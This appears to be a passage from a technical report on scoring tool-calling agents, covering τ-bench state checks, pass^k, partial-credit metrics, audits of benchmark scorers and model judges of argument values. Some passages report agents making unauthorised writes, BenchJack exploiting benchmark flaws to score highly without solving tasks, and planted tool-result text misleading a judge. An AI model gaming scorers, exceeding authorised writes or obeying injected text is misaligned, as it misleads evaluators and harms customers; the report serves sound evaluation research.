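### Judging the outcome instead of the call

In a long conversation, many sequences of calls can lead to the right result. An agent might look up an order twice, or check the customer's address before the order instead of after. Comparing its calls with a reference list would penalise these harmless differences. *τ-bench* and its successor τ²-bench, both from the company Sierra, avoid the problem by using a *state check*, which compares the final contents of the database with the expected contents.

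The agent receives a set of tools and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The script tells her to find out both amounts and choose whichever option saves more money. The correct outcome is a single return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures "54.04" and "41.64".

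When the conversation ends, the scorer multiplies two results:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first score is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the reference writes produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. An agent that returns the right bottle but omits one of the required figures scores zero. Agents may read any data and word their replies however they like.

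Comparing calls with a reference answer works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the simulated customer's script did not specify a payment method, the customer might choose a different one in each run, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. To find such gaps, the benchmark's makers ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task with a low success rate.

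*τ²-Bench* keeps the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and adds 114 telecom support tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent can turn on roaming for a phone line, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do. For telecom tasks, the scorer tests conditions such as whether the phone has service. The framework can also check whether particular calls took place or whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, but according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success on retail and airline tasks depends only on the database and the required information.

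Giving the simulated customer tools also made the simulation more reliable, because the phone's state limits what the customer can truthfully report. The simulated customer had an error rate of 16% and a critical error rate of 6% in telecom, compared with 40% and 12% in the older retail tasks.

The policy makes the benchmark partly a test of authorisation. The airline's rules forbid changes to a basic economy flight, so an agent that makes one at a customer's request leaves the final database wrong and fails. But many rules concern what the agent must do *before* a write, and an agent can break those rules and still leave the correct database. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent can earn full marks even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The unconfirmed writes that Sankar and colleagues stopped in τ²-bench were violations of this kind.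 Comparing only the final databases can also miss temporary damage, such as a wrong address that the agent enters and later corrects.

A high score does not measure whether an agent's calls were authorised unless the task contains a policy. Even then, it covers only the rules whose violation changes something the scorer checks. BFCL's single-turn tasks contain no policy, so an agent that would refund anyone who asked could still get a perfect score on them.

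### Success on every run

Language models can respond differently each time, so an agent that handles a task correctly once may fail on the next attempt. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this called *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of *k* independent runs of a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of a task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

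$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

or about 43%. The similar-looking *pass@k*, which is common in tests of programming, is the chance that *at least one* of *k* runs succeeds. For the same agent and eight runs, it is above 99.99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works, but a shop can't issue eight refunds and keep the best.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes, and average over the tasks:

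$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Pass^8 depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. An agent with a 90% average could succeed 90% of the time on every task, which gives the 43% above. Or it could always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, which would give a pass^8 of 90%. In the original retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. So its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, though it was still far from consistent. When failures are concentrated like this, a company can have a person handle the kinds of request that usually fail, which it couldn't do if failures were random.

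### All-or-nothing and partial credit

A task may need several calls, and benchmarks differ on what to do when only some of them are right. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, converted seven public benchmarks to one format and scored them all with the same four metrics:

- *Strict precision* gives a task 1 if the model made the right number of calls and every function name is right, and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, it ignores the arguments.
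- *Flexible precision* is the share of calls with the right function name.
- *Strict parameter accuracy* is the share of calls with the right name and exactly the right arguments.
- *Flexible parameter accuracy* also accepts arguments that merely resemble the reference, with a score of at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.

If the model leaves out a call, the scorer fills the gap with an empty one that counts as wrong.

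Suppose the shop's agent should look up the order, refund the headset and email the customer. The table shows how one error affects the score and includes BFCL's rule for several simultaneous calls for comparison.

| Single error | BFCL's rule | Strict precision | Flexible precision | Strict parameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $174 instead of $54 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Exchange tool instead of refund tool | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
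| No email | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Unneeded fourth call to another tool | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The refund of the wrong amount gets full marks on both precision metrics and might also pass the flexible argument test. If the scorer compares the arguments as one string, seven of the eight words in "order id A 1182 amount 54 currency USD" match, which gives a similarity of 0.875.

The difference is large in practice. Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their own data and gave it 20 candidate tools per task. On single-turn conversations, its strict precision was 93.0%, compared with 70.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. But the two models were almost equally likely to get a call completely right, with strict parameter accuracy of 31.6% for the trained model and 30.3% for Gemini. Some of the rejected arguments were probably acceptable rewordings, since the trained model scored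 52.4% on the flexible measure.

Strict scoring can fail to distinguish between models on multi-turn tasks, because one wrong call reduces the score for the whole conversation to zero. GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude 4.6 Sonnet all had a strict precision of 0.0% on these tasks, but their flexible precision was 16.1%, 22.5% and 34.8%. All three ran without extended reasoning. The scorer compared their calls with a fixed script, so a model got no credit for recovering from a mistake.

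Partial credit is useful for comparing models and finding where they fail. For calls that change data, all-or-nothing scoring is closer to what matters, because a refund call that gets two of its three arguments right is still wrong if it sends the customer $174 instead of $54.

*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of function calls in conversation, gives text values partial credit based on how closely their meaning matches the reference, and marks all other values right or wrong. Partial credit makes sense for the body of an email, but order numbers are usually text too, and an agent that gets one digit wrong may refund someone else's order.

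### Counting errors by type

No single score, strict or flexible, can show what an agent tends to get wrong. Suppose that the reference answers contain *G* calls in total and the model makes *P*. Of these, *M* can be paired with a reference call of the same name, and *C* of the pairs also have the right arguments. Three separate rates follow:

$$\text{missed} = \frac{G-M}{G}, \qquad \text{needless} = \frac{P-M}{P}, \qquad \text{wrong arguments} = \frac{M-C}{M}$$

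These errors cause different kinds of harm. If an agent misses a refund, the customer will probably complain and the shop can still pay. A needless refund costs money that the shop may not get back. A refund with the wrong order number leaves one customer unpaid and sends money to another by mistake. Each agent call must be paired with a different reference call, or a second $54 refund on the same order would match the same reference call and count as correct.

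Different kinds of error also need different remedies. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once. It made all 100 calls when it could write a short program that called the functions. A developer who saw only a lower accuracy score might have spent time rewriting parameter descriptions, which would not have helped.

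Some evaluations break argument errors down further. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) reports separately whether a model used the right argument names and the right values. *CONFETTI* uses another language model to identify parameters that the model invented, and counts them. An invented value is particularly risky when a call changes data, because it can be well formed but have no basis in anything the customer said.

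### Recent scores

On 26 October 2026, the independent tracker LLM Reference listed 56 model variants on version 4 of BFCL, with overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The top score dated from April.

Patel and colleagues tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 of version 4's single-turn tasks. They used their own scorer, which requires every call to be correct. With ordinary JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 86.4%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, scored 81.9%, while GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest, scored 72.2%. The margins of error are about four or five points, so the difference between the two Claude models could be chance, but the difference between the two OpenAI models is less likely to be.

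A score on these tasks partly measures how well a model copes with a particular format, so GPT-4o is not necessarily the better agent. When the models expressed the same calls as Python code, GPT-5.6-Sol rose to 82.8% and GPT-4o fell to 55.0%, mainly because it wrote line breaks incorrectly in longer scripts.

Scores on τ²-bench have risen quickly. When the telecom tasks appeared in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of them and GPT-4.1 on 34%. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* reports a run that Sierra itself submitted in March 2026, in which GPT-5.2 simulated the customer. Averaged over four trials, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B succeeded on 97.8% of telecom tasks, 84.4% of retail tasks and 81.5% of airline tasks.

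Sierra's mean for the three domains was 87.9%, close to the 86.7% that Qwen's developers reported for the same model. The developers had used corrected versions of some airline tasks. Later that month Sierra released τ³-bench, which, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, includes task fixes from the community and new tests of voice agents and knowledge retrieval. Scores are not strictly comparable if they come from before and after such fixes, or if different models played the customer.

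The telecom result leaves little room for improvement. In nearly one in five simulated airline conversations, the agent still left the wrong bookings in the database or failed to tell the customer something they needed to know.

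## How often benchmark verdicts match expert review

Leaderboard scores depend on the scorer marking each run correctly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked this marking by having experts re-mark 496 runs from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%.

### Four benchmarks re-marked by hand

The team ran Kimi-K2.6 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, and MiniMax-M2.7 on BFCL v4, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench. The last two benchmarks give an agent tools from many MCP servers and use a model judge to score the result. Three experts read the full record of each run, including the tool calls, their outputs and any changes to the data, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They resolved disagreements by adjudication.

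| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge compares the answer with a list of claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax-tree matching and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge writes criteria, then applies them | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

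Fixed rules did not consistently beat model judges, since BFCL had a higher rate than MCP-Atlas. The samples were small, and the 95% intervals run from about 6% to 17% for τ²-bench and from about 22% to 40% for LiveMCPBench. The gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the middle two could be. A different agent might also change any of the rates, because it would make different mistakes.

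The experts' verdicts also have limits. The review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per run, so if all three experts read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other before adjudication, so some of the 92 disagreements may involve runs that were hard to judge. The experts also judged only whether the agent had achieved the user's objective. If an agent refunded the right $54 without verifying the customer, they could reasonably have called the run a success. The 18.5% is therefore mainly an error rate for judging correctness, and it provides little evidence about whether scorers detect unauthorised calls.

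A strict comparison can fail runs in which the agent did the task, as happened on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. In one batch of 50, the scorer failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the simulator's state did not match the reference. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had done the task, but their results differed from the reference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. Sometimes the scorer ended a run before the agent reached a step that would have corrected an earlier one. Whether such a run should fail depends on whether the temporary error could do harm in real use.

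### A wrong failure and a wrong pass

Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, eight were false failures, in which the agent succeeded but the scorer failed it, and three were false passes.

In one false failure, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The database matched the reference, and so did all five tool calls. But the scorer also searched the agent's messages for the text "1628", because whoever wrote the answer key had included flights that the customer was cancelling. The agent failed, while one that wrongly told the customer $1,628 would have passed. (The paper labels this a retail task although it concerns flights, so it may come from the benchmark's airline set.)

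Faulty answer keys are common in the older airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Many of the fixes Sierra made to *τ²-Bench* tasks for τ³-bench came from outside audits.

In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The task's reference database was the same as the starting one, and no other rule required a return, so the agent passed by changing nothing. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the reference contains no returns. If the shop's policy ruled them out, the transfer may have been defensible, but the experts judged that the agent had failed.

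False passes matter more for safety than false failures. A false failure can waste a developer's time or delay a useful product, but developers usually investigate failures and may find the error. They have less reason to inspect a pass. If a scorer passes an agent that refunds the wrong customers, the company may deploy it and learn of the problem from its accounts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *Veritas* that when developers use a scorer to select improved versions of an agent, they also optimise for any flaw in the scorer.

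Many tasks should leave the database unchanged because they test whether the agent refuses a request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and decline if it is non-refundable, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state. On the original τ-bench, a do-nothing agent scored 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks.

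Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on 146 airline and banking tasks in the τ²-bench family. Doing nothing passed the database comparison on 24 of them, and on 23 of those it earned full marks because no other check applied. On another 33 tasks, the scorer rejected inaction but accepted at least one near-miss, meaning the reference solution with a step removed or an argument slightly changed. An unchanged database is still fairly good evidence that the agent made no forbidden write, but not that it could have helped the customer.

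The opposite problem is an agent that completes the task but also makes changes the user didn't authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which writes the user had authorised for each task. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised write, such as a comment on an internal ticket after answering a customer's email. The rate was 4.1% when excluding ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any write counted as a violation. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal about 88% of the time, but 23.9% of DeepSeek's runs included an unauthorised write, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5.4's. A scorer that checks only for the requested result would rate the two models about equally.

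### One setup, 23 scores

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

Part of the variation comes from the marking. For every task, one model call lists the key points a good solution should cover, and a second call judges the run against that list. The list is new each time, so the same behaviour may pass against one list and fail against another. The second call can also give different verdicts on the same borderline run. The tasks have human-written reference steps, but the software uses them only if the first call fails. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the one the benchmark's paper recommends.

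The rest of the variation comes from the agent, which redid the tasks each time. The audit's methods section attributes all the variation to the evaluator, but its results section correctly attributes it to both. Separating the two effects would require saving one set of runs and scoring it repeatedly.

Experiments on other benchmarks separate variation in the scoring from variation in the runs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave MCP-Atlas's judge identical input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, reran 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. Two tasks changed from failure to success, which raised the success rate from 73% to 87%. τ-bench's scorer always gives the same result for the same run, so the difference came from the agent or the simulated customer.

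The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. At 5.4 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by about six points on average. For comparison, if each of the 95 tasks were an independent coin toss with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047$$

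or 4.7 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that reliably passed the easy ones and failed the hard ones would have a steadier total than the coin tosses. LiveMCPBench's total was no steadier. Either many individual verdicts were close to chance, or something affected whole runs at once, such as a server that was down.

### Letting state checks overrule the judge

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark called Tool-Veritas, which is separate from *Veritas*. After each turn, fixed programs check the state of a simulated environment, such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. If any required check fails, the task fails. A model judge then assesses only what a program can't easily test, such as whether the agent communicated clearly. The judge cannot override a failed check, so a fluent message announcing a refund gets no credit if no refund took place.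 The agent may correct a call that returned an error, and the benchmark records success after a repair separately from success at the first attempt.

Experts reviewed 420 runs, from six models on 70 tasks each, and agreed with the benchmark on 401, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts passed, which is a safer error than passing a bad run. But the benchmark failed only 74 runs in total, so the experts overturned about one failure in four. These errors affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 66 successes by both counts, while GPT-4o mini had 58 by the benchmark's count and 64 by the experts', so scoring errors accounted for most of the eight-run gap the benchmark showed between them.

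The 95.5% is not directly comparable with the agreement rates in the audit. The tasks differ, the experts saw six agents instead of one per benchmark, and the team assessed its own design. Vaghasiya and colleagues therefore present the figure as support for the method, not as a ranking of benchmarks. A fairer test would apply the new method to the saved runs from the old benchmarks. The judge made little difference, since 348 runs passed the state checks and 346 passed overall. Tool-Veritas relies on the judge to check compliance with policy, so the experiment is weak evidence that the judge would catch a refund that was correct but unauthorised.

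*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support for state checks. The researchers reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the scorer rejected a valid solution or the task was broken. They found no errors in the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, which checks records in a business system. However, they sampled only failures, so their study can't show how often these benchmarks pass a run that should fail.

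### What the scorers measure

A state check also relies on the simulated tools working as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software returns the message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's makers disclosed this shortcut in their paper, but not to the agent. The scorer counts that message as evidence of the write, so the score measures whether the agent sent the right payload.

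The same audit found that a τ²-bench tool can add data to a suspended phone line because somebody disabled the check that should prevent it. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that add data to a suspended line and then reactivate it, and the scorer passed all of them. None of the benchmark's reference solutions does this, so the flaw may never have affected a published score.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues took a wider view and sorted the scorers of nine agent benchmarks by what they mainly measure:

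- Six measure an outcome, such as the final database, a correct answer or whether software tests pass. τ-bench is one of them.
- BFCL measures whether a call meets a specification.
- ToolBench uses a model judge without a correct answer to compare against.
- ComtradeBench, an earlier benchmark from members of the same team, measures the form of a submission and the agent's own report about it. A set of invented trade records scored 0.987 out of 1, exactly the same as the correct records.

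The researchers ran four of these scorers on prepared answers and classified the other five from their code. BFCL's syntax-tree scorer gave the expected verdict in all 2,000 trials. This is compatible with the audit's 20% disagreement rate, because a scorer can apply its answer key perfectly and still fail a good agent if the key is wrong or too narrow. The audit also covered multi-turn tasks.

These studies mostly concern accidental errors, but an agent may also find a way to raise its score without doing the work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated system that searches benchmarks for ways to do this. They report that it found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. None of the ten is among the four benchmarks that Vaghasiya and colleagues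 audited, and the result does not show that published scores came from cheating. But a high score alone is not proof of ability, and anyone relying on one should check how the agent earned it.

The most common major weaknesses let the agent affect the environment where the scorer ran or the output the scorer relied on. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, up to three rounds of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks to under 10%. On others, a patch stopped the first exploit, but BenchJack soon found another. Wang and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks need a redesign that isolates the scorer from the agent.

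### What an evaluator should report

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend separate scores for whether the agent called the right tools, whether it completed the task and whether a check confirmed the outcome. An agent that writes data also needs a score for authorisation. A shop might learn that its agent refunds the right amount in 95% of runs but verifies the customer in only 80%, which a single success rate could fail to show.

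Evaluators should run each agent several times and report the average score with the number of runs and the standard deviation. If single runs vary as much as they did on LiveMCPBench, the average of five has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a two-point lead would be weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Evaluators who use a model judge should also have it score some saved runs several times to measure how much of the variation comes from the judge.

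People should check a random sample of passes as well as failures. Suppose the scorer passes a share $p$ of all runs, and experts reject a share $f$ of the passes and accept a share $g$ of the failures. The corrected success rate is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

For Tool-Veritas, $p$ is 346/420, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 19/74, so the success rate rises from 82.4% to 86.9%. A small sample can miss rare false passes. If experts check 100 passing runs and reject none, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 3%, and at 10.8 minutes per run the check would take 18 hours. Running a do-nothing agent takes much less effort and exposes the crudest false passes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a recent tool-use benchmark, reports that such an agent succeeded on none of its 397 validation tasks.

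## Experiments on models that judge tool calls

Benchmark scorers need an answer written in advance. When a shop's agent proposes a refund to a real customer, no such answer exists, so any automatic check of whether the refund is correct has to use the conversation and the records. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models as judges in *From Text to Voice*.

A reference call may not be the only acceptable response. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Jamaica. The reference is a call to a search tool, but the agent answers "Kingston" without searching. The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked this answer wrong when they saw the reference and right when they didn't. They also gave all three agents in the comparison higher scores without the reference. Some of that increase probably comes from fairer marking, but some may come from missed errors. The sample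 prompt covers only whether the agent chose the right tool or rightly chose none, so a judge that followed it literally would pass a $174 refund for a $54 headset.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Two experts reviewed 200 of these disagreements and sided with Gemini in 52% of them and GPT-5 in 48%, so neither judge's decisions could be used as the standard for checking the other's.

### What a rubric asks

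A rubric splits the judge's task into narrower questions. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, use one to score test scenarios that their software generates from tool descriptions. It has four dimensions:

- *Need:* Did the task require a tool at all?
- *Selection:* Did the agent choose suitable tools, prefer the most specific ones and include every tool the task required?
- *Order:* Did the calls follow a logical and efficient sequence, with each call made after the ones it depends on? The judge skips this for a single call.
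- *Arguments:* Did the agent supply every required argument, with the right name, value, type and format, and nothing extra?

The judge scores each question from 0 to 10. The software averages the scores within each dimension, scales them to between 0 and 1, and then averages the dimensions.

The prompt also tells the judge to apply *cascading penalties*, which lower several argument scores because of one serious error. A wrong argument name or a missing required argument brings the scores for value, type and format close to zero. A wrong value does the same to type, format and the score for extra arguments. For the $174 refund, with the lowered scores set to exactly zero, the effect is:

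| Score | Without the cascade | With the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments present | 10 | 10 |
| Names | 10 | 10 |
| Value | 0 | 0 |
| Type | 10 | 0 |
| Format | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing extra | 10 | 0 |
| Arguments, scaled | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Overall, with full marks for need and selection | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Even with the cascade, a refund of more than three times the right amount scores 0.78. For a payment, the lowest dimension (here 0.33) is more useful than the average. None of the questions covers whether company policy allows the refund.

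Karumuri and colleagues rescored their 391 records with a judge from a different model family. The two judges' tool-calling scores had a correlation of 0.79, and both found wrong values to be the most common argument error by far. The study did not compare either judge with human reviewers, so both could be wrong even where they agree.

### Comparing judges with people and with rules

Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, did make that comparison. Their benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 500 should not lead to a call. The judge, GPT-5.2, sees the reference calls. It matches tool names exactly and then decides whether the arguments mean the same as those in the reference. Three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts:

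| Judge's verdict | Number reviewed | Share confirmed by each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95%, 99%, 95% |
| Missed call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Needless call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Wrong argument | 100 | 93%, 92%, 88% |

The judge can detect missed and needless calls by comparing names, so perfect agreement on them is unsurprising. Checking arguments requires interpretation, such as deciding whether two descriptions of a date cover the same period. Even though it had the reference, the judge was wrong on 7 to 12 of the 100 argument errors it reported, depending on the reviewer.

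*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier systems, scored the same tool calls with and without the reference. On the hardest requests, each judge agreed with a rule-based scorer only 77% to 82% of the time without the reference, and larger models did little better than small ones. The researchers made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the reference the same, so some of the disagreement may come from judges accepting a reasonable alternative. The rule-based scorer also compares the names of arguments but not their values, so it would give the $174 refund full marks.

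Wrong values are the most common error in FC-RewardBench, which Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ToolRM*. They took 1,500 single-turn requests from BFCL and paired each correct call with an incorrect one that a model had produced. The error is a wrong value in 650 pairs, a wrong function name in 403 and a wrong number of calls in 245. Every language model they tested as a judge picked the correct call more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, choosing between two calls is easier than assessing the single call that a judge sees in live use, because the difference between the two shows where the error might be.

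### Five ways a correct value can reach a call

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested judges on single values. The judge reads the conversation, the parameter's description and one proposed value, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the value is to be correct. Developers often shorten long histories to save space, so the researchers gave the judges only the last few calls and the first 1,000 characters of each result. They then used text matching to sort values by where they came from:

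| Path | Source of the value | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The conversation and tool results that the judge receives | The customer typed "A-1182" |
| History-only | A part of the history that the judge does not receive | The price of $54 comes late in a long order record |
| Format | Text that expresses the value differently | The customer wrote "1 April 2026" and the call contains "2026-04-01" |
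| Default | The schema | The currency is USD unless the customer asks for another |
| No source | No matching text anywhere | The agent refunds half the price of the headset, $27 |

Judges use the scoring scale very differently. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B accepted 80% of correct values only when the cut-off was as low as 0.002, while another judge reached 80% at 0.631. The researchers therefore gave each judge its own acceptance threshold, τ, on each benchmark, set so that the judge accepted 80% of all correct values. If $A_\tau(p)$ is the share of correct values on path $p$ that a judge accepts, the *derivation gap* is

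$$\text{Gap}_\tau(p) = A_\tau(\text{visible}) - A_\tau(p)$$

A judge that accepts 90% of correct visible values but 60% of correct history-only values has a history-only gap of 30 percentage points.

The study covered seven judges. Two, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The study tested the judges on three benchmarks: 630 requests from FC-RewardBench, multi-step tasks (such as travel booking) from ComplexFuncBench, and financial queries from FinTrace. The table gives the lowest and highest gap among the seven judges, in percentage points.

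| Benchmark | All paths except visible | Main path on that benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench | 22.67 to 36.13 | History-only: 55.97 to 80.54 |
| FinTrace | 23.30 to 30.68 | No source: 23.29 to 32.47 |
| FC-RewardBench | 0.63 to 12.29 | Default: 14.40 to 50.51 |

The history-only gap arose because the judges never received the relevant text. The gap for defaults is harder to explain, since the FC-RewardBench requests were short enough to show in full and the schema given to the judges stated the default. The judges' suspicion of defaults was also unwarranted, because 77% of the default values were correct, compared with 75% of the visible ones. On FinTrace, only 45% of the values with no source were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones, so some of the caution there was reasonable.

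### Hiding the source

The derivation gap describes only correct values. To measure how well a judge separates correct values from wrong ones, Ma and colleagues used *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score, $s$, than a randomly chosen wrong value, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

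Suppose two correct values score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The correct value scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong value, so AUROC is 75 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

In a controlled test, the researchers moved one correct value from the user's request into the result of an earlier tool call in each of 257 FC-RewardBench tasks. That result listed eight entries, and the request contained enough information to identify the right one. The right entry came second in one version, where the judge could see it, and last in the other, beyond the 1,000-character limit. Both versions kept a wrong entry in view.

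AUROC for the four judges in this test was between 91.89 and 99.88 when the right entry was visible, and fell to between 39.80 and 49.03 when it was hidden. When the correct value was compared only with the one from the visible wrong entry, AUROC was between 26.71 and 39.88, so the judges usually scored the wrong value higher. A judge that detected the missing information would have scored both values as uncertain. In the shop, if an order record were cut off after the $120 keyboard and before the $54 headset, a judge like these would tend to score a $120 refund above a $54 one.

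Three of the judges could read the full history, which brought their scores back up to between 98.39 and 99.86. But on ComplexFuncBench, the full history did not raise AUROC for any of them on values with no source, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's by 13.83 points. It can't help with defaults either, because the judges tested on defaults already had all the information. Repeating the default next to the proposed value made little difference. The judges seem to need to be told what the value should be in each call, and they do not reliably work it out themselves.

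### Deriving the expected value first

The remedy, called DEREF, supplies that statement. A separate model, the deriver, reads the full history and the schema but not the proposed value. It writes down what each argument should be and where that value comes from, or that the history does not determine it. The judge then reads this note along with its usual shortened input. For the refund's currency, the deriver might write that the customer did not name one, so the default of USD applies.

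On the test with the hidden entry, DEREF raised AUROC to between 98.40 and 99.59. The full history alone did about as well, so the three ordinary benchmarks are better evidence for the method. DEREF improved all four judges on each of them, by 1.44 to 22.14 points. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.92 with the shortened input, 85.45 with the full history and 95.09 with the note. It scored 90.27 when it read the full history and reasoned at length before judging, so extra reasoning does not account for the whole improvement.

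Hiding the proposed value from the deriver reduces the risk that it will endorse that value. The deriver named wrong values from ComplexFuncBench as the expected answer 6.61% of the time when it was shown them, and 1.10% of the time when it was not.

The main drawback is the time needed to write the notes. The deriver writes a separate note for each argument, and each took between 2.4 and 7.3 seconds on average, depending on the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B then needed about a tenth of a second or less to judge a value with the note. Someone grading several agents on the same task can reuse the notes, but in a live call each note is usually used only once, because each argument has only one proposed value.

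A judge that relies on the note will also repeat the note's mistakes. In notes that named the correct value, Ma and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. In one case, the user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the altered note gave the time as 15:00. All four judges then rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, although the request was still in their input. This example is extreme, as all four judges reversed both verdicts in only 14 of 749 cases.

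The researchers point out that an attacker could cause the same failure by planting text in a tool result that misleads the deriver. A note that names one acceptable value can also lead the judge to reject another. For three of the four judges, DEREF did not shrink the gap on FinTrace for values with no source. The study did not test frontier models as judges, so the size of the problem may differ for them.

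### From grading finished runs to gating live calls

A judge's mistakes in grading finished runs distort a score, but people can review a sample before they act on the score. If the judge instead decides which live calls can run, each mistake either lets a wrong write through or blocks a correct one.

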